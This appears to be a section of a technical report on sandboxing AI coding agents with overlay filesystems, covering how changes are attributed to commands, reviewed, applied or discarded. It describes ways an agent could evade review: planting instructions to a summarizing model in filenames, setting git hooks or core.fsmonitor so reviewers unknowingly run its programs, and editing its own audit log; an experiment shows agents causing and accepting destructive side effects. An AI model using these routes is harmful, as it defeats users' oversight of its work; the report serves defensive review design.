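The note means that the AI agent could have changed its settings or read the credentials without leaving an entry in the upper layer, not that it did. A reviewer who sees both the SSH agent and `github.com` in the note knows to check the remote repository for new commits before discarding anything.

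## Can the record show which command made which change?

A single upper layer can't show which command made which change. It holds the final state of each path, but not the order of the changes, the versions in between or the process responsible. To connect changes with commands, a harness has to save the state of the files between commands or trace which process writes to which file.

### One file, three commands

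Suppose the lower layer has a file `settings.ini` with the lines `timeout = 30` and `retries = 3`, and the agent runs three commands:

1. `./configure.sh` changes the timeout to 90.
2. `npm run format` rewrites the file and, because of a bug, drops the `retries` line.
3. `sed -i 's/90/60/' settings.ini` changes the timeout to 60.

The upper layer then has a `settings.ini` with the single line `timeout = 60`. A comparison with the lower layer correctly reports the file as changed, and a diff shows both differences. But the value 90 is gone, and nothing connects the missing line with the formatter. The file's modification time falls during the third command, so a reviewer who relied on it would blame `sed` for the formatter's bug.

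OverlayFS has no history to save because, as Brown notes, it barely notices writes to a file after copy-up.

### A new layer for each command

The most direct solution is to stack upper layers as for consecutive sessions, but with a new one for every command. Before the third command, the harness would remount the overlay like this:

```
mount -t overlay overlay \
  -olowerdir=/s/2:/s/1:/lower,upperdir=/s/3,workdir=/s/w3 /merged
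```

Comparing each layer with the stack below it gives a separate change list for each command:

| Command | `settings.ini` in its layer | Difference from the layers below |
|---|---|---|
| `./configure.sh` | `timeout = 90`, `retries = 3` | Timeout changed from 30 to 90 |
| `npm run format` | `timeout = 90` | `retries` line removed |
| `sed -i` | `timeout = 60` | Timeout changed from 90 to 60 |

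This also preserves some temporary files. If the agent writes a script in one command, runs it in the next and deletes it in a third, the script is still in the first command's layer. A file that one command both creates and deletes still disappears.

A layer holds the changes made during a period of time, whichever process made them. If the first command starts a development server in the background and the server writes a cache file during the fifth command, the file ends up in the fifth layer. Commands that run in parallel share a layer.

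The layers can take up a lot of space, because each command that edits a file copies the whole file up again. Twenty commands that each append a line to a 10 GB disk image would use 200 GB on a filesystem that can't clone files.

### What the stack costs

Remounting is the main difficulty. OverlayFS fixes its layers at mount time, so the harness would have to stop the agent's shell, servers and file watchers after every command to unmount the filesystem cleanly. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that restarting the agent's process took 0.4 to 17 seconds in its workloads. Remounting also discards the kernel's cache of file names and metadata.

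Open file descriptors make it risky to force the unmount with `umount -l`. A server that still has a log file open would continue to write to the old upper layer, which is now a lower layer of the new mount. Those writes would appear under the wrong command and break the rule against changing a lower layer in use.

Lookups become slower as the stack grows, because the kernel may have to search every layer for a file that exists only at the bottom. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) measured read and write times for a 1 MB file with up to 50 layers. The first read of shared data slowed steadily from about 1.3 to 5.7 milliseconds. For data already in the top layer, reads stayed at about 1.4 milliseconds and writes at about 2.5. If every file had the same delay, a build that opened 10,000 files from the bottom of a 50-layer stack would take about 44 seconds longer.

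**The kernel allows up to 500 layers**, but the mount command can fail with far fewer. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots because the mount options were too long. In a 2023 *ovl* commit, Brauner explains that the older mount interface takes all options as one string, so 500 layers had been possible only in theory. The commit lets programs add layers in separate calls, as has the `lowerdir+` option since Linux 6.8. Zhong and colleagues ran their tests on Linux 6.8, so the failure at 50 reflects how they mounted the overlay more than a limit of OverlayFS itself.

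A harness can keep the stack short by reusing the upper layer if a command leaves it empty. In a typical run from Dong and colleagues' tests, 77% of the steps only read files. At that rate, 500 layers would be enough for about 2,000 steps. The harness can also merge old layers for the mount and keep the originals elsewhere for the change lists.

### DeltaBox switches layers in place

Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for agents that try several approaches to a problem and return to an earlier state when one fails. Its filesystem, DeltaFS, is a modified OverlayFS module that can change its layers without a remount. At a checkpoint, it makes the current upper layer read-only and puts an empty upper layer on top. If nothing has changed since the last checkpoint, it adds no layer.

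DeltaFS gives each layer switch a generation number and records in each inode the generation in which the kernel last looked up the file. When a process uses an open file, the kernel compares the inode's number with the current one and, if they differ, looks the file up again in the new stack. A read then continues from the read-only layer, while a write first copies the file into the current upper layer. A server can therefore keep its log file open through a checkpoint without altering the saved layer.

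After a rollback, a process may still have a file open that existed only in the discarded layer. DeltaFS lets the process keep using a nameless copy of the file, so the file doesn't reappear in the merged view.

On programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, DeltaBox took 0.07 milliseconds for the filesystem part of a checkpoint and 0.19 milliseconds for that of a rollback. A baseline that used `rsync` took 143 milliseconds to save the files and 334 milliseconds to restore them. DeltaBox also saves the running process's memory, which brings the totals to 10.83 milliseconds for a checkpoint and 1.86 milliseconds for a rollback. The checkpoint normally runs while the agent waits for its language model, so it doesn't delay the agent.

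Lookups in DeltaFS still slow down as layers are added, and the limit of 500 layers still applies. Neither mattered much in these tests, where the stack never had more than 15 layers, but a long session that never rolls back could have far more.

Because DeltaFS builds on OverlayFS, a script should be able to compare its saved layers in the usual way. The paper evaluates rollback but not change lists. DeltaFS covers only the task's repository, so its layers don't include packages that the agent installs elsewhere in the virtual machine.

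### YoloFS keeps a journal

YoloFS, the filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, doesn't use a stack. An OverlayFS upper layer mirrors the directory tree of the project, so a file's location in the layer also determines its path in the merged view. YoloFS separates the two with three structures:

- The flat file store is one directory that holds the contents of all new and changed files under plain numbers.
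- The override tree, which the kernel keeps in memory, maps each affected path to a file in the store, to an original file or directory, or to nothing.
- The journal is a file to which the kernel adds a record whenever the override tree changes.

An S record (stage) means a path now points to a file in the store. A D record (delete) means a path no longer exists, and an R record (rename) means an object has moved. Each record also includes what the path pointed to before.

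The paper illustrates this with six system calls on a directory `a` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`. In the records, `∅` means that nothing was there before:

| Call | Journal record | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `open(a/x, O_TRUNC)` | `S a/x 1 a/x` | `a/x` points to a new, empty file, number 1 |
| `write()` | None | The data goes into file 1 |
| `unlink(a/y)` | `D a/y a/y` | `a/y` is gone from the agent's view, but the original stays on disk |
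| `rename(a/x, a/y)` | `R a/x a/y 1 ∅` | `a/y` points to file 1, and `a/x` is gone |
| `mkdir(c/)` | `S c/ 2 ∅` | `c` points to a new directory, number 2 |
| `rename(a/, c/b/)` | `R a/ c/b/ a/ ∅` | `c/b` points to the original `a`, without any copying |

The agent now sees `y` and `z` in `c/b`. A program produces the change list by replaying the journal and comparing the result with the original files. It reports that `a` became `c/b`, `x` was deleted and `y` was modified. With OverlayFS's default settings, the sixth call would have failed with `EXDEV`.

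The summary leaves out that the new `y` used to be `x`, but the journal records it. However, as the second call shows, the journal doesn't include individual writes. If one command writes to the same file ten times, YoloFS keeps only the last version.

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command by adding a P marker to the journal, so the records between two markers are the changes from one command. If a later command opens a changed file for writing, YoloFS puts the new version in a new file in the store and keeps the old one. In the `settings.ini` example, the store would hold all three versions, and a reader could use the second command's records to find the missing `retries` line.

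Because each record includes the previous state, YoloFS can list one command's changes without replaying the whole journal. Creating a file and changing one both produce an S record, and the previous state shows which of the two happened.

An agent can return to an earlier snapshot. Doing so adds a T (travel) marker but deletes nothing, so the user can still see what the agent tried and abandoned.

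The S, D and R records don't include which process made a change, so YoloFS would also list a background server's new file under whichever command was running at the time.

### How YoloFS compares with OverlayFS

Zhong and colleagues compared both filesystems with plain ext4 on a 16-core server with a SATA solid-state drive. They first measured how fast a program could read and write a 1 GB file that was already in the writable area, in pieces of 4 KB:

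| Operation | ext4 | YoloFS | OverlayFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential read from disk | 0.5 GB/s | 0% | +1% |
| Sequential read from memory | 2.5 GB/s | +1% | −23% |
| Sequential write | 0.9 GB/s | −2% | −15% |
| Random read from disk | 0.03 GB/s | −2% | 0% |
| Random read from memory | 2.3 GB/s | 0% | −19% |
| Random write | 0.8 GB/s | −1% | −12% |

OverlayFS was slower for writes and for reads from memory, but not for reads from disk. The 23% difference for reads from memory amounts to about half a microsecond per 4 KB read, which is too little to matter for an agent that reads a few hundred source files.

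YoloFS was also faster for most metadata operations. For files already in its writable area, listing directories, renaming and deleting were even faster than on ext4, because YoloFS only updates its tree in memory and adds a line to the journal.

In the most realistic test, a script followed a developer's work through a real series of Linux kernel patches. It set up a working copy and built the kernel. For each patch, it then searched and read the relevant files, edited them, rebuilt the kernel and made a git commit. YoloFS took about as long as ext4, plus 3.5 seconds at the end to apply more than 100,000 files to the original filesystem. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS.

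To match YoloFS's snapshots, the researchers remounted OverlayFS with an additional layer each time, so the 18% difference doesn't apply to the basic method with one upper layer per session. They attribute the difference to these remounts and to slower file operations. A single upper layer would also slow file operations, though there would be fewer layers to search.

The researchers also compared their system with an OverlayFS setup they had built themselves, and a different setup might have done better. The test left out the time an agent spends waiting for its model. According to LayerFS, a project described below, agents spend only about 10% of their time running shell commands. If so, slowing those commands by 18% would lengthen the whole session by less than 2%.

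Speed is therefore a weak reason to choose YoloFS over a single upper layer. Its per-command history is a better reason, but YoloFS requires installing a kernel filesystem that supports only Linux 6.8 and 7.0.

### Branching without OverlayFS

Some newer systems avoid OverlayFS because they need many copies of a running environment at once. TClone, by Huang and colleagues, copies a whole desktop session, including open windows and running programs, so that an agent can try several actions in parallel. Its filesystem takes snapshots that share unchanged disk blocks. Linux normally keeps a separate copy of the same file in memory for each snapshot, so TClone changes the kernel to let all branches read from one cached copy until one of them writes to it.

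In a complete agent test, TClone was up to 1.9 times as fast as copying virtual machines and 1.5 times as fast as CRIU, a program that saves and restores running processes. Neither comparison measures OverlayFS. The paper's direct evidence against OverlayFS is that reads are slower from deep stacks of layers, which affects a harness only if it keeps adding layers.

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends gVisor, a program that imitates the Linux kernel without being part of it. All file operations already pass through gVisor, so it can give each branch its own view of the files and copy a file only when the branch first writes to it. This needs neither root privileges nor a kernel module, and it also works on Macs and, through WSL 2, on Windows.

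The researchers tested it with Innovus, a chip-design program that loads slowly. Copying a running session took 1.03 seconds, while saving the design and loading it in a new process took 86.5 seconds. Copying was 84 times as fast mostly because it avoided reloading the program, so an agent that mainly runs short shell commands would gain much less.

Both systems are designed to copy and restore sessions quickly, not to list changed files. Neither leaves an OverlayFS upper layer to read, so a user who wanted a list of changes would have to compare two branches.

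LayerFS is closer to what a reviewer needs. According to its website, it mounts a temporary workspace for each shell command and saves any changes as a commit when the command ends. It includes files that git ignores, and it can show which step wrote each line of a file. In the `settings.ini` example, it would show that the `sed` command wrote `timeout = 60`. It wouldn't show which command deleted the `retries` line, because a deleted line has no entry to look up. The reviewer would have to go through the commits to find that.

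### Pairing the change list with a command log

A much simpler approach is to keep one upper layer and have the harness log when each command starts and ends. A script can then match the files' timestamps with the log:

| Question | Can the timestamps answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which command last wrote to a file? | Usually, from the modification time |
| Which command last changed a file in any way? | Usually, from the change time (ctime) |
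| Which command changed a file first? | Sometimes, from the creation time of the upper copy |
| Which command deleted a file? | Rarely, because many whiteouts can share one timestamp |
| What did the file contain in between? | No |
| Which files did the agent create and later delete? | No |

The creation time shows when copy-up happened, unless a program has since replaced the file. On filesystems that record it, such as ext4, `stat -c %w` prints it. In the `settings.ini` example, `sed -i` creates a new file, so all three timestamps date from the third command.

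The answers also assume that only one command was running at a time and that no program reset the modification time. If two subagents were working in parallel, a timestamp may fit a command from each. The text of the commands can sometimes show which one made the change, for instance if only one mentions the file, but the text doesn't help with an opaque build script.

A harness can learn much more by scanning the upper layer after each command. It notes each entry's inode number, size and change time, compares them with the previous scan, and saves a copy of every file that is new or different. This needs no remount, and the agent's background processes can keep running. At an assumed 5 microseconds per entry, scanning 20,000 entries takes a tenth of a second. Saving the copies takes longer unless the filesystem can clone files, and a copy may be incomplete if a background process is writing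 to the file then. For the three commands above, the harness would save all three versions of `settings.ini`.

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant with a similar record. The application watches the agent's actions, computes a fingerprint of every file an action touched, and writes the results to a log. The agent has no tool for writing to this log, but this gives limited protection because the agent can run shell commands and the log is in the project's folder. A harness that scans an upper layer should keep its log and saved copies outside the merged view, where the agent can't reach them.

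### Tracing the process

Only a record made while the programs run can show which process wrote to a file. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a tracer with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel in response to certain events. Agent-Warden records when a process starts another process, loads a program, exits, or reads, writes or renames a regular file. It can follow a child process that detaches from the terminal or exits within milliseconds, which a harness's own log may miss.

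When an agent's process writes to a file, Agent-Warden marks the file and any process that later reads it. In one test, these marks revealed a chain of processes connected through a file that didn't appear in the application's log. The tracer made the tested workloads 0.2% to 3.5% slower.

For `settings.ini`, the trace would show that the formatter, `sed` and `configure.sh` all wrote new contents, but not which of them removed the `retries` line, because the tracer doesn't save file contents. It doesn't track deletions either, so it couldn't identify the process that removed `README.md`. It works best alongside saved versions of the files, and is most useful when background processes or parallel agents make the timing ambiguous.

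### When one layer per session is enough

One upper layer is enough if the user only has to decide whether to keep the resulting files. Someone who asked for a bug fix and gets six changed source files can read the diff without knowing which command made each edit. If the result is bad, discarding everything and running the task again is often easier than finding the command that caused the problem.

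A finer record is worth the effort if the user wants to undo one step of a long session and keep the rest. It also helps after a suspected attack, when someone needs to know which dependency's install script changed `~/.bashrc`. An agent can correct its own mistakes during a session only if it can see what its last command did.

One layer per request is a good compromise for many users. The agent is idle between its answer and the user's next message, so the harness can stop any remaining processes and remount without interrupting work. A session with twelve requests needs twelve layers, far too few for slow lookups or the length of the mount options to become a problem. If a layer contains something unexpected, the user only has to check the commands logged for that request.

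## How is the list used to review, apply or discard an agent's changes?

The user discards a session's changes by deleting the upper layer. Applying them takes more care, because a program has to alter the real files, and the user may have edited some of them in the meantime. Both decisions depend on a review, but the change list is often too long to read in full.

### Discarding

Deleting the upper layer undoes every recorded change, including deletions, because the kernel never wrote to the original files. The originals, including files that git ignores and the history in `.git`, still have their old contents, permissions, dates and hard links. The user should unmount the overlay first, since the kernel doesn't support changes to the upper layer while the overlay is mounted.

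Discarding the upper layer undoes only the writes that went through the overlay. By default, jai, a sandbox for AI agents from Stanford, puts an overlay over the home directory but lets the agent write directly to the directory where the user started it. Discarding the upper layer would then remove an unwanted line from `~/.bashrc` but leave every edit to the project in place. It also wouldn't undo pushed commits or leaked secrets.

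Renaming a rejected upper layer and keeping it for a few days is safer than deleting it at once, because the user may later want a file from it.

### How `try` applies changes

Lamprou and colleagues describe how `try` copies a session's results to the real system. It walks the upper layer from parents to children, so a new directory exists before its files arrive. What it does next depends on the entry:

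| Entry in the upper layer | What `try` does to the real files |
|---|---|
| Regular file | Replaces the original with it |
| Symbolic link | Removes any existing file and creates a link with the same target |
| Whiteout | Deletes the original file or directory |
| Opaque directory | Removes the original and puts the new directory in its place |
| Directory where the original is a file | Replaces the file with the directory |

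The paper also describes an ordinary directory as replacing the original one, but `try` must keep the original's unchanged files. Otherwise, an edit to `src/a.py` would delete the rest of `src`.

If the upper layer and the target are on the same filesystem, `try` renames each file into place. This is quick even for a 10 GB file, and other programs read either the old version or the new one. Otherwise `try` uses `mv`, which copies the data, so a program that opens the file before the copy finishes may read only part of it. A script can avoid this by copying to a temporary name beside the target and then renaming the copy.

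The choice between renaming and copying also affects hard links. In the worked session, `notes.txt` and `notes-copy.txt` were two names for one file, and the agent changed only the first. A rename replaces only `notes.txt`, which matches the merged view. An earlier version of the tool, PaSh's *try* (2023), uses `cp -fa`, which normally writes into the existing file, so both names would get the new contents. Similarly, if the agent patched a package file that pnpm had hard-linked, copying the patched file back this way would also change the file in pnpm's shared store.

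That version, 0.2.0, mishandles three other cases. It doesn't check for opaque directories, so `build/old.o` would remain. For a whiteout it runs plain `rm`, which can't delete a directory, and its `ln -s` fails if a file already exists at the link's path. The 2026 paper describes correct handling of all three, so it is worth checking which version is installed.

A script should apply the change list, not the raw upper layer. Copying the whole upper layer would replace `data.bin` with an identical 2 GB file. On a mount with metacopy, it could overwrite a disk image with zeros because the upper file holds no data. With redirects, it could delete `data` and create an empty `archive`, so the script has to move `data` to `archive` before applying the edits inside it. `try` avoids the metacopy and redirect problems because its mounts use the `user.overlay.` prefix, which turns both features off.

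Copying only the listed files also limits the harm from a faulty comparison. An edit that the comparison misses stays in the upper layer, whereas a script that copies the whole layer would apply that edit to the real files without anyone having seen it.

According to ManKier, the overlayfs-tools command `vacuum` removes upper-layer copies that the session never modified, and `merge` applies the remaining changes to the lower layer and empties the upper one. With jai, the user unmounts the overlay and copies the files by hand. Copying doesn't carry out deletions, so the user also has to find the whiteouts and delete the files they mark.

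### Applying part of the list

A user may want the bug fix but not the new configuration file. `try` has options to include or exclude paths, and it can show individual changes before the user decides. Lamprou and colleagues warn that a selection can be inconsistent, for example if it includes a new file but excludes the new directory that contains it. `try` prints a warning in that case, and the user can make another selection because the session is still on disk.

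Other inconsistent selections produce no warning:

| Applied | Left out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of `README.md` | Creation of `docs.md` | The renamed text is gone from the project |
| New value in `.git/refs/heads/main` | New files in `.git/objects/` | The branch points to a commit that git can't find |
| SQLite database `app.db` | Its log `app.db-wal` | The latest transactions may be missing, or the database damaged |
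| A call to a new function in `main.c` | The function itself in `util.c` | The build fails |

The git example can easily happen by accident, because `.git/objects/` contains many files with meaningless names and is an obvious thing to filter out. It is safest to treat `.git` as a unit, apart from hooks and settings, which need a separate decision.

For source code, the user can apply the selection to a clone of the project and run the tests there. The tests should run in a sandbox, since they execute code that the agent wrote.

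### When applying stops halfway

Linux can replace one file in a single step, but it has no general operation that replaces many files together. A power failure, full disk or permission error partway through applying the changes can leave the project with a mixture of old and new files. When one change fails, PaSh's script prints a warning and continues with the next, and it cannot undo the earlier ones.

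If the program moves files out of the upper layer and stops partway, running it again will usually apply the remaining changes, because they are still there. Undoing a partial run is harder, because the upper layer holds only the new versions and the program has already overwritten some of the old ones. The user needs a snapshot of the project from just before the program starts, or at least a copy of every file it will replace or delete.

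Another method is to prepare the finished tree beside the original. The program clones the project, applies all the changes to the clone, flushes it to disk, and exchanges the two directories:

```
mv --exchange -T ~/app.new ~/app
```

GNU `mv` has had this option since coreutils 9.5. It swaps the two directories in one step and leaves the old project at `~/app.new`. A shell or server already running in the old directory stays there after the swap, so the user should close such programs first.

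### If the user edited the same files

A script that only checks whether a path exists can overwrite the user's work. PaSh's script checks the real path only to label a file as added or modified, then copies the agent's version over it, erasing any edits the user made there during the session.

To prevent this, a script needs the base, the version from which the agent started. If the session used a snapshot as its lower layer, the snapshot is the base. Before replacing a file, the script compares the user's current version with it. If they are identical, the agent's version can go in. If they differ, the script can refuse to continue or attempt a three-way merge, which combines both sets of edits by comparing each version with the base. Git can do this for single files, even outside a repository:

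```
git merge-file -p ~/app/src/main.c ~/snap/src/main.c \
  ~/s1/upper/src/main.c > merged.c
```

The three paths are the user's version, the base and the agent's version. An exit status of zero means that git found no conflict.

| What the agent did | What the user did | What a script can safely do |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a file | Nothing | Take the agent's version |
| Edited a file | Edited other lines | Merge, then run the tests |
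| Edited a file | Edited the same lines, or deleted the file | Ask the user |
| Deleted a file | Edited it | Ask the user |
| Created a file | Created a different file at the same path | Ask the user, since there is no base |
| Deleted a directory | Added a file to it | Delete only the files on the change list |

In the last row, applying the directory's whiteout would normally delete the directory recursively, including the user's new file.

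If the lower layer was the live project, the user's edit has already overwritten the base version of the file. You could still detect the edit from hashes recorded before the session, but a merge needs the old text. Git may have that text for tracked files if the user had committed or staged that version.

*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system that automates the whole procedure. The system gives each agent a clone of the project instead of an overlay and keeps a second clone as the base. When the agent tries to apply its work, the system first checks every changed file without modifying the project. It merges edits to different lines, but if any two edits conflict, it rejects the entire batch and returns the conflicting line numbers to the agent.

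A merge can have no conflicting lines and still break the program. In one of Zhao's tests, one agent renamed a function while another added a call to the old name elsewhere in the file. Aegis OS can run a command, such as a compiler check, on the merged files before it applies them. With the check on, it caught the error in all ten trials. It also caught conflicting edits to the same line in all ten trials. The trials repeated simple, constructed cases, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often it would miss real conflicts. A compiler check would also miss a merge that compiles but gives wrong results.

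Zhao describes the final writes as atomic, but all ten tests for half-applied batches use conflicts that the system finds before its first write, so they don't cover a crash during the writes.

### Long lists, filters and summaries

Reviewing changes once, when the agent tries to apply them, can replace many approvals during the session. Zhao analysed logs of 52 real coding sessions with 28,087 tool calls, all from one organisation. A harness that asked before every change would have interrupted the user 14,974 times, compared with 1,397 times if the agent worked in an isolated copy and the harness asked at each attempt to apply changes. Zhao's time estimates come from a separate set of scripted sessions and assume five seconds per prompt, which may be enough to approve a single command but is far too little to read a list of changes from a whole task.

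The length of the list is the main difficulty. One `npm install` can add tens of thousands of files, and the YoloFS test that followed a series of kernel patches ended with more than 100,000 files to apply. Most reviewers will need a filter, and each common one can hide something important:

| Filter or summary | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Leave out `node_modules` and similar directories | A patched package that runs with the next test |
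| Leave out `.git` | A new hook, or a setting that makes git start a program |
| Leave out everything in `.gitignore` | Changes to `.env` and other credentials |
| Print one line per directory | One odd file among thousands |
| Leave out changes to permissions | A script that has become executable |
| Ask a language model for a summary | Anything that the model omits or misjudges |

Patterns can also match more than the user intended. The `-i` option in PaSh's script takes a regular expression and matches it against the full path of each upper-layer entry. Since a dot matches any character, `-i .env` also drops `src/environment.ts`. The upper layer is normally in a temporary directory under `/tmp`, so `-i tmp` drops every path. The script then prints no list and doesn't prompt the user, as if the command had changed nothing.

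The script leaves ignored paths out of both the list and the applied changes. A bad pattern can therefore discard some of the agent's work, but it can't let an unseen change through. Hiding caches from the reviewer and then applying them anyway would be much riskier. In the 2026 version of `try`, `-i` instead hides files from the running command, and `-E` excludes paths at the end. Using `-i node_modules` to shorten the list would now start the agent in a project without its dependencies.

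`try` also has an add-on that sends its output to a language model. The model is prompted to summarize the effects for non-experts, with the most important first, and to note whether any sensitive directories are involved. Lamprou and colleagues report that users found the add-on helpful, but they don't measure how often its summaries miss something. `try`'s usual output gives paths and kinds of change, not file contents, so a model given only this output couldn't distinguish a harmless edit to `~/.bashrc` from a malicious one. The agent also names the new files, so it could put instructions to the model in a filename.

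Sorting the list is safer than shortening it. A tool can put files that run automatically first, then changes outside the project, then source files, and finally dependencies and caches. Often the user doesn't need to apply the dependencies. They can review and apply `package-lock.json`, which records the exact package versions, and then reinstall the packages from it.

### Files that run later

Some files deserve attention first because a program will execute them, or commands in them, during the user's ordinary work. Docker and Zhao both publish lists of such files in a project. An overlay that covers the home directory can also contain changes to shell start-up files:

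| Files | When their commands run |
|---|---|
| `.git/hooks/`, `.git/config` | At a commit, a push or another git command |
| `~/.bashrc`, `~/.zshrc`, `~/.profile` | When the user opens a shell or logs in |
| `.github/workflows/`, `.gitlab-ci.yml` | On a build server, usually after a push |
| `Makefile`, `package.json`, `build.rs`, `.cargo/config.toml` | During a build or installation |
| `.vscode/tasks.json`, `.idea/` | When the user opens the project in an editor or runs a task |
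| `.claude/settings.json`, `.codex/config.toml`, `.gemini/settings.json` | When the user next starts that AI agent |

`git diff` never shows a new hook in `.git/hooks/`, but the hook appears in the upper layer as an ordinary new file. The reviewer should also check `.git/config`, because its `core.hooksPath` setting can make git run hooks from another directory.

A reviewer who runs git inside the merged view may unknowingly start a program the agent chose. The agent can arrange this by changing `core.fsmonitor`, which can name a program for `git status` to run, or `diff.external`, which can do the same for `git diff`. Comparing the files with plain `diff` avoids this.

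Users of Aegis OS can approve all of an agent's commits for an hour in advance, but changes to files on Zhao's list still need separate approval. In a test with ten such files, Aegis OS stopped for approval every time. Zhao also tested an imitation of the sandboxes in common coding agents, which let the agent write directly to the project. It blocked changes to six of the files but allowed changes to `build.rs`, `Makefile`, `package.json` and `.cargo/config.toml`.

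All ten files were on the list that Aegis OS checks, so the test can't show whether the list is complete. It omits `conftest.py`, for example, which the Python test program pytest loads automatically. Zhao acknowledges that ordinary source files also remain a risk, since the user will eventually run them. A list of special files helps reviewers decide what to read first, but they still need to review the other code before it runs outside the sandbox.

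### Why people discarded changes

Lamprou and colleagues report that users of `try` rejected the results of commands for several reasons. Some commands had written outside the expected directory, for instance by creating extra files in the home directory. Others had changed more than the user expected, such as `chmod +x *`, which made every file in a directory executable. Several users discarded the effects of mistyped commands for installing Python and Perl packages.

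In these cases, a quick look at the paths and the length of the list would probably have revealed the problem. A mistake inside a file the agent was supposed to edit is much harder to notice from the list.

People also used `try` to keep only part of a result. One colleague of the researchers ran a training job, inspected the saved versions of the model and kept only the best one. A teaching assistant used it to guard against unintended effects from students' programs. The paper doesn't report how many people used `try` or how often they accepted a change they later regretted.

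### Can an agent review its own changes?

Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent would notice damage if it saw a list of file changes after every command. They designed 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as running a linter (a program that checks code for errors), had a destructive side effect. The cause was in a readable script in three tasks, behind a Makefile or a chain of scripts in five, and in a compiled program without source code in three.

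The researchers gave the tasks to four agents without YoloFS, and to Claude Code with it. In the YoloFS runs, Claude Code saw which files each command had created, changed or deleted, and could return to an earlier snapshot. The prompt had no instruction to look for damage.

| Agent | Result in the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 |
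| Copilot | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 |
| Gemini | Damage in 9; failed to run the command in 2 |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Undid the damage in 8; accepted it in 3 |

Codex asked for approval because its sandbox had blocked the command, not because it had recognised the danger. Its question showed the command but not its hidden effects, so a user might well have approved it.

With YoloFS, Claude Code reacted to effects that didn't fit the command. After the linter deleted two files, it reasoned that this was unusual for a linting tool and went back. It accepted the damage in these three tasks:

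- **`deploy`:** The script copied the source code to `staging/` and then deleted `src/`. Claude Code noticed the deletion but considered it part of a normal deployment.
- **`install`:** The setup script overwrote `config.json` and `.env` with production defaults. Claude Code judged the new contents safe and expected for an installation.
- **`config-fix`:** A compiled program reset `config.json` and `settings.yaml`. Claude Code read both files and took the changes for the fixes that the program was supposed to make.

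In all three cases, the list was correct and the agent misjudged what the user wanted. Someone who knew that `.env` had contained working credentials could have seen the problem at once. YoloFS doesn't let an agent apply its own changes, so the user could still have rejected them. The experiment didn't include human reviewers, so it can't show how many would have rejected the changes.

The comparison between Claude Code with and without YoloFS is good evidence that a list of changes helps, because the agent program and model were the same in both cases. But the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so one deleted file was easy to spot. After a real build, that deletion could be one line in a list of thousands. The sample is also small. 8 successes in 11 tasks would be compatible with a true success rate of about 39% to 94% even if the tasks had been chosen at random, which they weren't.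 The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026, and newer models may do better.

A larger test would need real repositories with noisy builds, several current models and repeated runs of each task. Some of the damage should be subtle, such as one altered line in a file that the command was supposed to edit. The test would also need commands that delete files for good reasons, to measure how often an agent undoes legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code with YoloFS 112 routine tasks, and it completed 99% of them. But each task involved a single file operation that the user had explicitly requested, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent would judge an unexpected but harmless side effect.
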